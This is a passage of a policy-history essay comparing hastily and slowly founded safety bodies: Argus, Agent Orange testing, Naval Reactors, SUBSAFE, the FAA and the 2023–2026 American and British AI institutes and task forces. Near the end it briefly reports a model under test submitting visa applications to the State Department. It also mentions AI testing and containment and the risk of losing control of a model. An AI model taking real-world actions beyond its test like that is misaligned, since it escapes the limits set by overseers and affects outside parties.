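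About seven hours after the first shot, following snowfall, an instrument on the Norton Sound's deck gave a much higher reading of 0.27 roentgens an hour, enough to exceed the Pacific limit in 14 hours. The commander dismissed it as spurious, partly because the ship's badges had not confirmed it. But sailors were scheduled to collect those badges an hour before the reading. Jones and colleagues noticed this timing problem but still agreed with him, because the bomb had exploded far above any weather.

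The altitude of the explosions is the best evidence that Argus harmed no one aboard. The warheads exploded 200 to 480 kilometres up, and the atmosphere stops gamma rays and neutrons from such explosions about 24 kilometres above the ground. A successful shot would therefore not have endangered the crews, whether or not they wore badges. The main danger was a missile failing near the ship. None of the three did, although the first went off course and exploded lower than planned.

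Argus is weak evidence about the effects of ARPA's founding, because the hurry came from the expected test ban and older organisations handled the ships and warheads. The commander also put off a launch at least once despite the deadline, firing the third missile five days late after high winds had stopped it twice.

### Project Agile

In April 1961 President Kennedy approved a centre in Saigon, with about four Americans, to test equipment and techniques for fighting communist guerrillas. William Godel, a senior ARPA official, had promoted the idea, and ARPA ran the work as Project Agile. Its budget was $11.3 million in 1962 and later reached about $30 million a year. The first three projects were a foam boat for the Mekong Delta, a study of military dogs, and the use of herbicides to clear roadsides and possibly destroy the guerrillas' food.

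South Vietnamese aircraft began test spraying herbicides in August 1961. ARPA called the results generally inconclusive, but Kennedy approved wider use that November. From 1962 to 1971 the US Air Force sprayed about 19 million gallons of herbicide over South Vietnam, more than half of it Agent Orange. One of Agent Orange's ingredients, the weedkiller 2,4,5-T, contained a highly toxic dioxin formed accidentally during manufacture. The mixtures in the first tests also contained 2,4,5-T. ARPA sponsored large trials in Thailand in 1964 and 1965 that included Agent Orange.

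In 1961, officials in Washington argued about whether the spraying would work, whether it would turn friendly villagers against the government, and whether other countries would call it chemical warfare. Health was not a main concern. HistoryNet notes that policymakers did not assume that herbicides would harm people, and American farmers had used these weedkillers for years. In 1962 a team under an Army Chemical Corps general reviewed ARPA's tests, mainly to see how well the spray cleared vegetation. There is no sign that anyone at ARPA ordered a health study of people in the sprayed areas, although the agency had its toxicology programme at the time.

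Some of the necessary knowledge already existed. In 1957 German researchers identified the dioxin as the cause of a severe skin disease in chemical workers. But they were studying factory accidents and exposures, and connecting their work with spraying in Vietnam would have taken a deliberate search.

The evidence that led the Pentagon to suspend Agent Orange came from outside the department. In 1969 a study for the National Cancer Institute linked 2,4,5-T to birth defects in laboratory animals, and the suspension followed in April 1970. The National Academies' *Veterans and Agent Orange* (1994) describes veterans' later health complaints and their lawsuits against the manufacturers. Later reviews have linked the herbicides to several cancers, including non-Hodgkin lymphoma.

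ARPA's tests were a tiny part of the herbicide spraying. Britain had already sprayed crops in Malaya in the early 1950s, and the Air Force might have used herbicides in Vietnam without ARPA's help. But a health study costs least at the testing stage, when only a few places have been sprayed, and ARPA ran that stage.

### Haste, secrecy or war?

Haste at ARPA's founding explains little about Agile, which began when the agency was three years old and had no fixed date to meet. Jack Ruina, the director from 1961 to 1963, never wanted the project and later called it "one big embarrassment to me". He thought ARPA would have stopped it if anyone senior had told him it was nonsense, but it had support at the top.

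War is a better explanation. Officials were weighing the risks of the spray against ambushes that killed soldiers, and the villagers had no say in the decision. Secrecy probably made matters worse by keeping outside scientists away from the early tests. Defense Media Network describes Agile as "highly classified", and *DARPA*, a history published for the agency's sixtieth anniversary, says the project ran with little oversight and was a lesson in what the agency should not be. But openness did not stop the spraying, which continued for years after about 5,000 scientists petitioned President Johnson in 1967 to end the use of herbicides.

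The founding may have mattered in one way, because ARPA's small staff and its habit of leaving hazards to others dated from 1957 and 1958 and lasted. As a result, nobody at ARPA had the job of asking about the villagers while the Army's chemical specialists judged Agile's spray as a military tool. However, McElroy designed ARPA this way more to avoid another bureaucracy and calm the military services than to save time.

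### What DARPA does now

DARPA still has only about 220 staff, and its programme managers usually stay for three to five years. It also still accepts failure, sometimes in public. In its 2004 race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert, the best entry covered about 7 miles of a 142-mile course. Every vehicle had to carry a remote emergency stop. In 2011 DARPA lost contact with an experimental hypersonic glider nine minutes into its flight, and an automatic safety system brought it down in the Pacific. Engineers had planned for failure in both projects, so nobody was hurt when they fell short of their goals.

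Rules for research on people are much stricter than in 1961. An ethics board must approve a study before it starts, and the Defense Department then does its own review. DARPA relies more on advice for wider hazards. In 2017 it announced $65 million for Safe Genes, a programme on controlling gene editing, and had the research teams work with legal, ethical and environmental experts. It later appointed the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof as its first visiting scholar on ethical, legal and societal questions. These advisers can change a project's design but can't halt the work, so they are not an independent safety authority.

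DARPA's managers also test proposals against a list of questions from George Heilmeier, its director in the mid-1970s. One question is about risks, which here mainly means the chance that the research won't work.

### What the copies changed

ARPA-H, the American health research agency that Congress first funded in 2022, uses Heilmeier's list but added a question about how a programme might be misused and how to prevent that. Following DARPA, it gives programme managers short terms and has no laboratories of its own. Congress also exempted it from the peer review that other federal medical research normally goes through. But it has a stronger outside check than DARPA, because companies need the FDA's permission before testing new drugs on people. The FDA does not report to ARPA-H, although both answer to the same health secretary.

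Britain's version of ARPA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), began work in January 2023 with £800 million. Its founding law has a section headed "tolerance to failure" but none on harm to people, which it leaves to existing regulators. Parliament also exempted ARIA from the Freedom of Information Act, so it is harder for outsiders to find out what the agency is doing.

In practice ARIA has been fairly open about its most controversial programme, whereas the American government did not acknowledge Argus, an experiment on the upper atmosphere, until March 1959, six months after the last test. In May 2025 ARIA announced £56.8 million for research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments on reflecting sunlight. It promised to publish environmental assessments, consult local people and ban toxic releases, and it appointed a committee of outside experts to oversee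 the work. But ARIA set most of these conditions itself, so it could relax them.

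## Do institutions founded without a race do better?

NASA and ARPA were both founded in response to Sputnik, so comparing them can't show how being founded in a race affects an agency. Five safety bodies with other origins make a better test. Only one of them, Britain's Health and Safety Executive, resulted from a long inquiry.

| Body | Start | What prompted it | Time from prompt to start |
|---|---|---|---|
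| Naval Reactors | 1948 | The US Navy's wish for nuclear ships, early in the Cold War | No single event |
| SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme | June 1963 | The sinking of the submarine Thresher | Under two months |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | December 1979 | The Three Mile Island accident | About eight months |
| Health and Safety Executive | January 1975 | An inquiry into Britain's workplace safety laws | About four and a half years from the inquiry's start |
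| Federal Aviation Agency, now Administration (FAA) | December 1958 | Mid-air collisions | Two and a half years after the deadliest, seven months after the last |

### Naval Reactors

Hyman Rickover set up Naval Reactors to develop nuclear engines for American warships. The Cold War made the work urgent, but there was no Soviet nuclear submarine to catch up with. Rickover held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, which gave him control of the money, the engineers and the technical rules. The first nuclear submarine, the Nautilus, sailed under nuclear power in January 1955.

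In September 1954 a small steam pipe burst during dockside tests of the submarine Nautilus. The shipyard had installed the wrong kind of pipe and couldn't say where else it had used that pipe, so Rickover had workers replace all the suspect piping, even though this delayed the first sea trials.

Rickover ran the office for almost 34 years. When he retired in 1982, President Reagan signed an order preserving its powers, and Congress later made them law, according to Bowman (2003), in *2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science*. The director is a four-star admiral with an eight-year term. Bowman (2000) told the Senate in *Statement of Admiral Frank L. Bowman* that the director has direct access to the Secretaries of the Navy and of Energy. The arrangement was still in place in May 2024, decades after Rickover retired, when Houston (2024), in *Statement of Admiral William Houston*, described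 being in the first year of such a term.

A joint NASA and Navy study (NASA, 2003) explains how the office finds faults. Headquarters had about 380 people, 300 of them engineers, and even the head of public communications had technical training. About 40 people, including contractors and heads of field offices, reported straight to the director. Contractors and field offices wrote to him every two weeks, and captains of ships at sea wrote every three months. Every technical manager affected by a critical decision had to agree to it. If nobody disagreed, managers still had to make sure someone examined the issue critically. The main contractors earned a fixed fee with no bonuses, so they earned nothing extra by finishing early.

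Naval Reactors doesn't have a strictly independent safety authority. One senior official represents reactor safety and has no responsibility for schedule or budget, but the director, who must deliver the engines, makes the final decision. The Manhattan District also made people with a schedule to meet responsible for safety. Naval Reactors differs in that its managers are nuclear engineers who expect to answer for their designs throughout their careers.

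By mid-2003 the US Navy had run reactors of 27 designs in 210 ships, for more than 5,400 reactor-years, without a reactor accident. The Soviet navy did much worse with the same hazard. In July 1961 a reactor on the submarine K-19, which had no backup cooling system, lost its coolant. Eight sailors who tried to rig an emergency supply died of radiation sickness within weeks. Both navies were in the arms race, so the race alone can't explain the difference.

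The American record has two weaknesses as evidence. Most of the office's technical rules are secret, and outsiders review little beyond new reactor designs, so the public relies mostly on the Navy's account of how well the office works. The term "reactor accident" also excludes accidents in which a reactor played only a part, including the loss of the Thresher.

### SUBSAFE

On 10 April 1963 USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that the Navy thinks a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room, and that salt water then short-circuited electrical equipment and the reactor shut down, leaving the submarine without propulsion. In this account, the crew tried to force water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air pipes froze and blocked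 them. The Navy later made it quicker to restart a reactor at sea.

The Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints. During its last overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on the condition that the testing didn't delay the ship, and found 14% below standard. At that rate, more than 400 joints would have been substandard. This is unusually direct evidence of production pressure, because the yard had a working test and an alarming result, but the deadline limited further testing.

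SUBSAFE's only purpose is to make sure that a submarine stays watertight and can get back to the surface. Other Navy programmes deal with fire, weapons and reactors. For every part critical to that purpose, workers must keep signed records of what they installed and how it performed in tests. If the records are missing, the Navy won't certify the part, however good the work. Auditors also choose a few critical components and trace each one back to the people who installed and tested it, their qualifications, and the source of the metal, according to NASA (2002), an earlier report from the joint study.

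Before a submarine can go to sea for trials, its programme manager must present the evidence to a senior official. An engineer from the office responsible for the technical rules and a representative of the SUBSAFE office must both attend and agree. Any of the three can stop the process until a problem is resolved. They review the submarine again after the trials. Programme managers, who have budgets and schedules to meet, can't waive the safety rules on their own.

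The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. The Scorpion had no SUBSAFE certificate, because the Navy had postponed that work to return it to service sooner. The cause is still disputed, and Sullivan said SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss. The Navy has never lost a certified submarine, according to NAVSEA, the command responsible for its ships.

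The comparison overstates SUBSAFE's effect. Thirteen of the 16 losses came before the end of the Second World War, so the rate had fallen before the programme began. Of the three later losses, one was caused by a battery explosion and fire and another by a collision. Only the Thresher is thought to have sunk from the kind of failure SUBSAFE covers. One such loss in 18 years suggests that the Navy could have expected three or four more by now without SUBSAFE. If that was the true rate, the chance of having none is about 3%. This is good evidence that the programme works, although the rate is estimated from a single sinking.

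SUBSAFE has also slackened at times. Reviews in the mid-1980s found that success had bred complacency, and staff had begun to treat standards as goals. The Navy strengthened its audits and gave them to an independent office. People can also lie in signed records. From 1985 to 2017 a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength tests on steel castings for submarines, and the Navy's audits didn't catch it.

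### The Columbia board's comparison

NASA began studying the Navy's methods in August 2002, six months before it lost Columbia. After the accident, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compared NASA with Naval Reactors, SUBSAFE and the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit company that independently checks Air Force rockets before launch.

The board found that the shuttle programme controlled its own engineering and safety, and that its manager had to balance cost, schedule and risk. Safety staff at NASA's centres drew most of their money from the activities they were checking. Government auditors had objected to this in 1990, but NASA hadn't changed it. NASA's first headquarters office for reliability, which had disappeared by 1963, had also depended on money from the human spaceflight programme. Since 1996 the Navy's reactor programme, Naval Reactors, had put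 more than 5,000 people through a seminar on the Challenger launch, while NASA made no comparable use of its own accidents in training.

The board recommended an independent technical authority to set requirements and decide on waivers. SpaceNews quotes its chairman, Harold Gehman, as unwilling to rely on good managers to step in a year or more later, "when cost and schedule pressures have resumed".

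The board admitted that NASA and the Navy programmes differ in size, complexity and mission. The technical differences matter most. Engineers design naval reactors to fail slowly, so that crews have time to respond, whereas a fault during a shuttle launch can kill within seconds. The Navy also develops each submarine from earlier ones and had thousands of reactor-years of experience, while shuttles had spent about three years in orbit in total. A spacecraft has less room for heavy safety margins, and its crew has fewer chances to recover from a failure. Partly for these reasons, NASA wrote many of its requirements as goals that it knew some designs would miss, so some waivers were unavoidable. This doesn't excuse NASA for treating foam strikes as routine.

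Budgets differ too. The board described SUBSAFE as relatively immune to budget pressure, but NASA's shuttle managers had to save money every year. An independent office doesn't help much if Congress funds too few engineers to staff it.

The board also presented both Navy programmes as examples of keeping technical authority separate from programme management. That description fits SUBSAFE, but NASA's 2003 study found that Naval Reactors settled technical disputes within its own chain of command, as the shuttle programme did. Naval Reactors is therefore better evidence for having long-serving expert managers than for the separation the board wanted.

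Other critics rejected the theory behind the comparison, which concerns "high-reliability organisations" that run dangerous technology for long periods with almost no serious failures. Boin and Schulman (2008), in *Assessing NASA's Safety Culture*, argued that the board had misread this research, and that NASA's human spaceflight programmes had never been such organisations and couldn't be. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, also thought the research had limited use for complex, high-risk systems. These objections are persuasive about the standard NASA should meet, but they don't weaken the case against letting one manager balance cost and schedule against safety, because that conflict exists whatever the technology.

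The board's rocket launch figures are less helpful. Air Force launches checked by the Aerospace Corporation failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The commercial rockets may have been newer or cheaper, so the checking may not explain the whole gap.

NASA found the recommendations hard to apply. A contributor to the agency's magazine recalled that board members, the outside reviewers of NASA's return to flight and NASA's leaders couldn't agree on what the board had meant (NASA, 2013). This led to false starts and uneven changes, though the writer thought NASA's safety culture was as good as it had been for a long time.

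### The nuclear operators' institute

The American companies that ran nuclear plants began planning their institute within months of the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, before the presidential commission had reported. They acted partly out of self-preservation, because another serious accident at any plant could have closed them all. The sociologist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book on the institute *Hostages of Each Other* for this reason. The institute's first head, Eugene Wilkinson, had been the first captain of the *Nautilus*, and many of its staff also came from the nuclear Navy. It could therefore start quickly, using habits that Naval Reactors had built up over 30 years.

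Teams of the institute's staff and engineers from other companies visit each plant about every two years. For around two weeks they watch people work, look for weaknesses and compare the plant with the best in the industry. The institute has no legal power to close a plant, so it relies on embarrassment and financial pressure. Chief executives learn one another's ratings at a private annual meeting, and the industry's mutual insurer charges badly rated plants more.

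Pressure from peers can fail for years until a regulator with legal power acts. The institute repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but its managers changed little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The institute wrote to the company's board of directors in early 1988, and the chairman and president soon left.

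The industry's performance improved. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and about one in 1990. Plants produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% by 2002. But it is hard to say how much of this the institute caused. Congress and the regulator also responded to Three Mile Island with new rules, better training and more inspectors, and operators were gaining experience. The figures start in 1980, just after the accident, so they don't show whether performance was already improving.

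Fewer shutdowns also made the companies money, just as fewer injuries had helped the Manhattan Project's schedule. The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was a harder test, because checking it for damage meant closing it. In 2001 regulators suspected cracks in the lid of its reactor vessel and drafted an order to close the plant by the end of the year, but they then let it run until February 2002. When it closed, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the lid's thick steel, leaving only a lining about a centimetre thick to hold in the cooling water. The institute's evaluators hadn't found the damage either. The regulator's inspector general concluded that the regulator had allowed the delay largely to spare the company money.

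### The Robens report and the Health and Safety Executive

Britain's approach was the slowest and most deliberate of the five. In 1970 the government appointed a committee under Alfred Robens, chairman of the National Coal Board, to review the law on safety at work. His own record was controversial because one of the Coal Board's waste tips had slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan in 1966, killing 144 people, most of them children in a school.

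In 1972 the committee reported that it had found nine main groups of safety laws, nearly 500 sets of detailed regulations and several separate inspectorates. It thought that so much law encouraged people to leave safety to the government. It proposed a single authority and a general duty on employers, who would work out most of the details with their staff. Critics replied that employers and workers often have opposing interests, so employers would need more compulsion than the committee wanted.

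Parliament passed the Health and Safety at Work Act in 1974, and the Health and Safety Executive opened in January 1975, taking in existing inspectors, including those for nuclear sites. An inspector can enter a workplace without warning, order an employer to correct a fault by a set date, or ban a dangerous activity immediately. A ban stays in force during an appeal unless a tribunal suspends it, so the employer bears the cost of the delay. The Executive can also prosecute.

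Deaths at work have since fallen sharply. In 1974, 651 employees died in accidents, about 2.9 per 100,000. In the year to March 2025, 124 workers died, or about 0.4 per 100,000, even though that count includes self-employed people.

The new system doesn't account for all of this improvement, because deaths were falling before it existed. Deaths in British coal mines dropped from 618 in 1947 to fewer than 100 a year by the early 1970s, a much steeper fall than in the number of miners. After 1974, many of the most dangerous jobs disappeared as mines and factories closed. Deaths also fell in countries with different systems. In the United States, which passed its own workplace safety law in 1970, they fell from about 38 a day that year to 15 a day in 2023, while the workforce roughly doubled. The two countries count deaths differently, but the similar trends suggest that much of the decline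 had causes other than the design of either agency.

The North Sea oil industry gives a more direct comparison. The Department of Energy, which wanted oil produced, was also responsible for offshore safety. In July 1988 explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform, killing 167 people. A public inquiry recommended moving responsibility for offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive, which took over in 1991. Britain had known since 1972 how to separate safety from production, but did not do so for offshore oil, one of its most dangerous industries, until the disaster forced the change.

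### The Federal Aviation Administration

The FAA was founded after a harm shock. In June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. Two more collisions, each between an airliner and a military jet, killed 61 people in April and May 1958. The day after the second of these, Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill for a new agency to control the airspace. President Eisenhower signed it that August, and the agency opened on December 31 with most of its staff drawn from an older aviation authority. The law also required the FAA to promote civil aviation, a duty that Congress reduced only in 1996.

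Long before 1958, the government let manufacturers' engineers approve some of their own companies' work on its behalf. In 2005 the FAA went further and let companies choose and manage these engineers. The practical argument for delegation is that the FAA could never employ enough specialists to check every part of a new airliner. But it left the engineers dependent on the company that wanted approval.

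In the 2010s Boeing wanted to compete quickly with a new Airbus, so it put larger engines on its old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. It added software called MCAS to push the nose down if the plane pitched up too steeply. During development Boeing gave MCAS more control over the tail and let it act on a single sensor. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on the FAA's behalf and FAA managers overruled their own engineers' concerns. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

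The FAA had a second chance to act between the crashes. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the aircraft would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or one every two or three years. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. It grounded them three days after the second crash, after China and most of Europe had already done so.

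The FAA's record is much better than this case suggests. American passenger airlines went almost 16 years without a major fatal crash, until an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025, killing 67 people. The FAA was created to prevent such collisions, and it had data showing that helicopters and airliners had come too close to each other near that airport more than 15,000 times in a little over three years. The founding shock evidently didn't keep its staff alert to that hazard 66 years later.

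The agency can also become stricter. After a panel blew out of a new 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA limited Boeing's production of the aircraft to 38 a month and didn't raise the limit until October 2025.

### What the good records share

| Body | Who can stop the work | Expertise | Inspection from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval Reactors | Its director, and engineers during a test | Engineers often stay for decades | Little |
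| SUBSAFE | Programme manager, technical authority or safety office | Career Navy engineers | By auditors outside each project but inside the Navy |
| Nuclear operators' institute | Nobody, though the regulator can | Navy veterans and staff on loan from plants | By rival companies and the regulator |
| Health and Safety Executive | Any inspector, by banning an activity | Career inspectors | Yes |
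| FAA | The agency, by grounding aircraft | Relied heavily on manufacturers' engineers | Weak in the 737 MAX case |

Long-serving expert staff are the most consistent feature of the agencies with good safety records. An inspector who knows less than the manufacturer has to take the manufacturer's word. Outside inspection seems less essential, since Naval Reactors has managed with little of it. However, that office has had unusually stable funding and a customer, the Navy, whose sailors live beside the reactors. Submarine designers and managers also routinely go to sea on trials, while few of the people who approved shuttle launches ever flew on the shuttle. Organisations without these advantages probably need outside inspectors.

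The authority to stop work isn't enough on its own. The FAA could ground the 737 MAX and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close Davis-Besse, but both hesitated when stopping would have cost a company money. Under SUBSAFE, a submarine stays in port until its builders prove it safe. In the 737 MAX case, as on the night before Challenger's launch, the people who wanted to stop had to prove their case. Tolerance of delay may therefore depend less on managers' courage than on which side has the burden of proof.

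These cases can't settle the question, because people study Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE for their famous safety records. Other organisations may have had the same features and failed.

### Does a slow founding add anything?

The Navy designed SUBSAFE faster than the United States created ARPA or NASA after Sputnik, and it has one of the best records of any safety programme. The FAA was also founded quickly, and its record is mixed. So a quick start doesn't make an agency careless, but the reason for the speed may matter. After an accident, founders know which failure to look for and the public will accept some delay to prevent another, whereas after a rival's success people want speed. But the effect of an accident fades over time, as SUBSAFE's slackness in the 1980s and the FAA's before the 737 MAX crashes suggest.

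A slow founding gives people time to merge overlapping laws and agree on one system, as the Robens inquiry did. Unions and employers both accepted the resulting law, which may help explain why its main powers have survived for more than 50 years. But SUBSAFE's core rules have lasted even longer, since 1963, even though the Navy issued them within nine months of losing the Thresher.

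## What safety provisions do hastily founded government AI bodies have?

Since 2023 the British and American governments have founded several AI bodies, one of them within days of the event that prompted it. Some assess the AI that companies build, while others exist to build AI, spread its use or develop it before China does. Bodies that assess AI can miss a danger or lose control of a model during a test, while those that build it can create new dangers, as the Manhattan Project's plants did.

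### Britain's taskforce

The British body that assesses AI was set up partly to help build it. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, ministers announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI system, such as the one behind ChatGPT.) They modelled it on the taskforce that had bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines, and said it would help the country "build and adopt" the next generation of safe AI. In June they chose as chair Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had recently published an essay urging companies to slow the race to "God-like AI". Hogarth's team, soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, concentrated on testing AI for dangers.

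Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister and hired fast. By his account, the department had one full-time researcher in advanced AI when he arrived. By the end of October 2023, the taskforce's researchers had about 150 years of combined experience in the field. On 2 November, at the end of an international summit at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute.

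To measure how well a model can hack, the institute lets it try, sometimes with the company's filters switched off. Because the institute handles dangerous systems itself, its engineers build sealed computer environments to contain them. It also tests whether models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

Companies supply the models voluntarily. In June 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promised Britain early or priority access, but Politico reported in April 2024 that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to testing before release. Cooperation improved later that year, when the institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the company released it.

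The UK's AI Safety Institute is a team inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and was not established by law. In February 2025 a new government renamed it the AI Security Institute, told it to focus on threats such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

### The American institute and its three names

The United States announced its equivalent quickly but was slower to start it. President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety on 30 October 2023, and two days later his administration announced a US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department. The institute had no director until February 2024 and signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, that August.

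President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after it was issued, according to Counsel Stack's legal reference page *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The institute survived because it sat inside an older agency, but Congress had never passed a law to define its work. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He kept the voluntary tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and added the job of defending American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. The centre therefore had to promote the industry as well as test its products, a combination that had already caused trouble at the Atomic Energy Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration.

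The name has since changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This is probably because of Trump's order of 29 September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the government, which Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump Announces Creation of ‘Super Intelligence Task Force’* describes. More importantly, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, reveals that CAISSI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. The Associated Press calls the centre an independent division of the Commerce Department, although it had always answered to the Commerce Secretary. An informal line to the White House is harder for outsiders to trace, and the White House has its own reasons for wanting American models released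 quickly.

### The June 2026 testing framework

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that created a separate testing system. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days, until 1 August, to do two things:

- design a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks, and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model"
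- design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

The NSA's director decides which models the framework covers. The 30 days run before release to selected partners, so the government could have more than 30 days before the general public gets the model. A separate clause bars using this part of the order to create a compulsory licence for new models.

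The framework's threshold depends only on cyber capability, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The order doesn't specify what should happen if a model does alarmingly well. It gives NIST only a consulting role and doesn't mention the testing centre that NIST already had. The NSA is also an awkward choice of judge because it breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, so a model that is good at hacking is useful to it.

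Outsiders know little about how the framework works in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing the test questions would help attackers and let developers train for the test. But that doesn't justify withholding a general outline of how the system works, and without one outsiders can't judge whether the reviews are thorough.

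The framework may also be less voluntary than the order suggests. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports that ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The American government can therefore stop a release, but it did so outside the testing framework, using a law meant to keep technology from foreign rivals.

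### The Genesis Mission and calls for a Manhattan Project

The Genesis Mission is the clearest American case of an AI programme justified as part of a race. Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI, and told the Energy Department to join its supercomputers, data and laboratories into one platform. TRT World's *Trump signs executive order creating 'Genesis Mission' AI initiative* reports that the order places the United States in a "decisive race" and compares the effort's urgency to the Manhattan Project's. The department had 270 days, until late August 2026, to show a first working result.

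The order's safeguards mostly concern secrecy, cybersecurity and control over who can use the platform. These would help keep a model out of a rival's hands, but they don't address the risk that an AI system directing a robotic laboratory chooses a dangerous experiment. The mission depends on the department's existing safety rules for that. The department still largely judges the safety of its own work, and its outside safety board oversees defence nuclear sites, not AI.

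The military and intelligence agencies have similar instructions. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum telling them to adopt AI faster and to make sure that the systems they use are "robust, steerable, controllable", according to the White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at every mental task. It asked for long-term contracts for AI companies and for the Pentagon's top priority rating, which Kennedy gave Apollo in 1962. The recommendation itself contained no safety provision.

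Supporters of a Manhattan Project for AI argue that falling behind China would be the greatest danger. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang replied in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an open bid for dominance would invite rivals to sabotage it. The wartime project is also a weaker precedent than the name suggests, because it could draw on DuPont's safety experience, while no company has comparable experience of containing AI more capable than its staff.

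### The Super Intelligence Force

The newest body was founded the fastest. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) lists the other leaders as the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out the next day that Trump had not said what powers it would have.

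The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. This began a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). By that count, the period ends on 12 February 2027. Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026) describes three committees, for incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The president's science advisers will write a risk report covering cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and the control of AI models. David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump, leads the study. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

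The task force first acted before that meeting. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that it was responding to an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications to the State Department. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* (Emergent) reports that the task force has since urged agencies to limit the legal liability of companies that report critical incidents.

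Aviation has a similar bargain. Since the 1970s, American pilots who report their own mistakes to a system that NASA runs have had some protection from penalties, and their reports have exposed hazards before any accident revealed them. But the protection covers only unintentional mistakes, and the aviation regulator can still ground an aircraft, a power the task force lacks over models.

On 3 December the task force and the companies set deadlines for four goals of the accord, which *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) describes as nonbinding. By 31 December each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor, but there is no penalty for missing the date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The deadlines for control standards and reviews by company boards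 fall in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The task force will expire within weeks of those dates unless Trump extends it, and it is unclear who would then check that the companies had done what they promised.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level, at which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet technically possible. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop for a lenient auditor, and an urgent search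 for ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they inspect.

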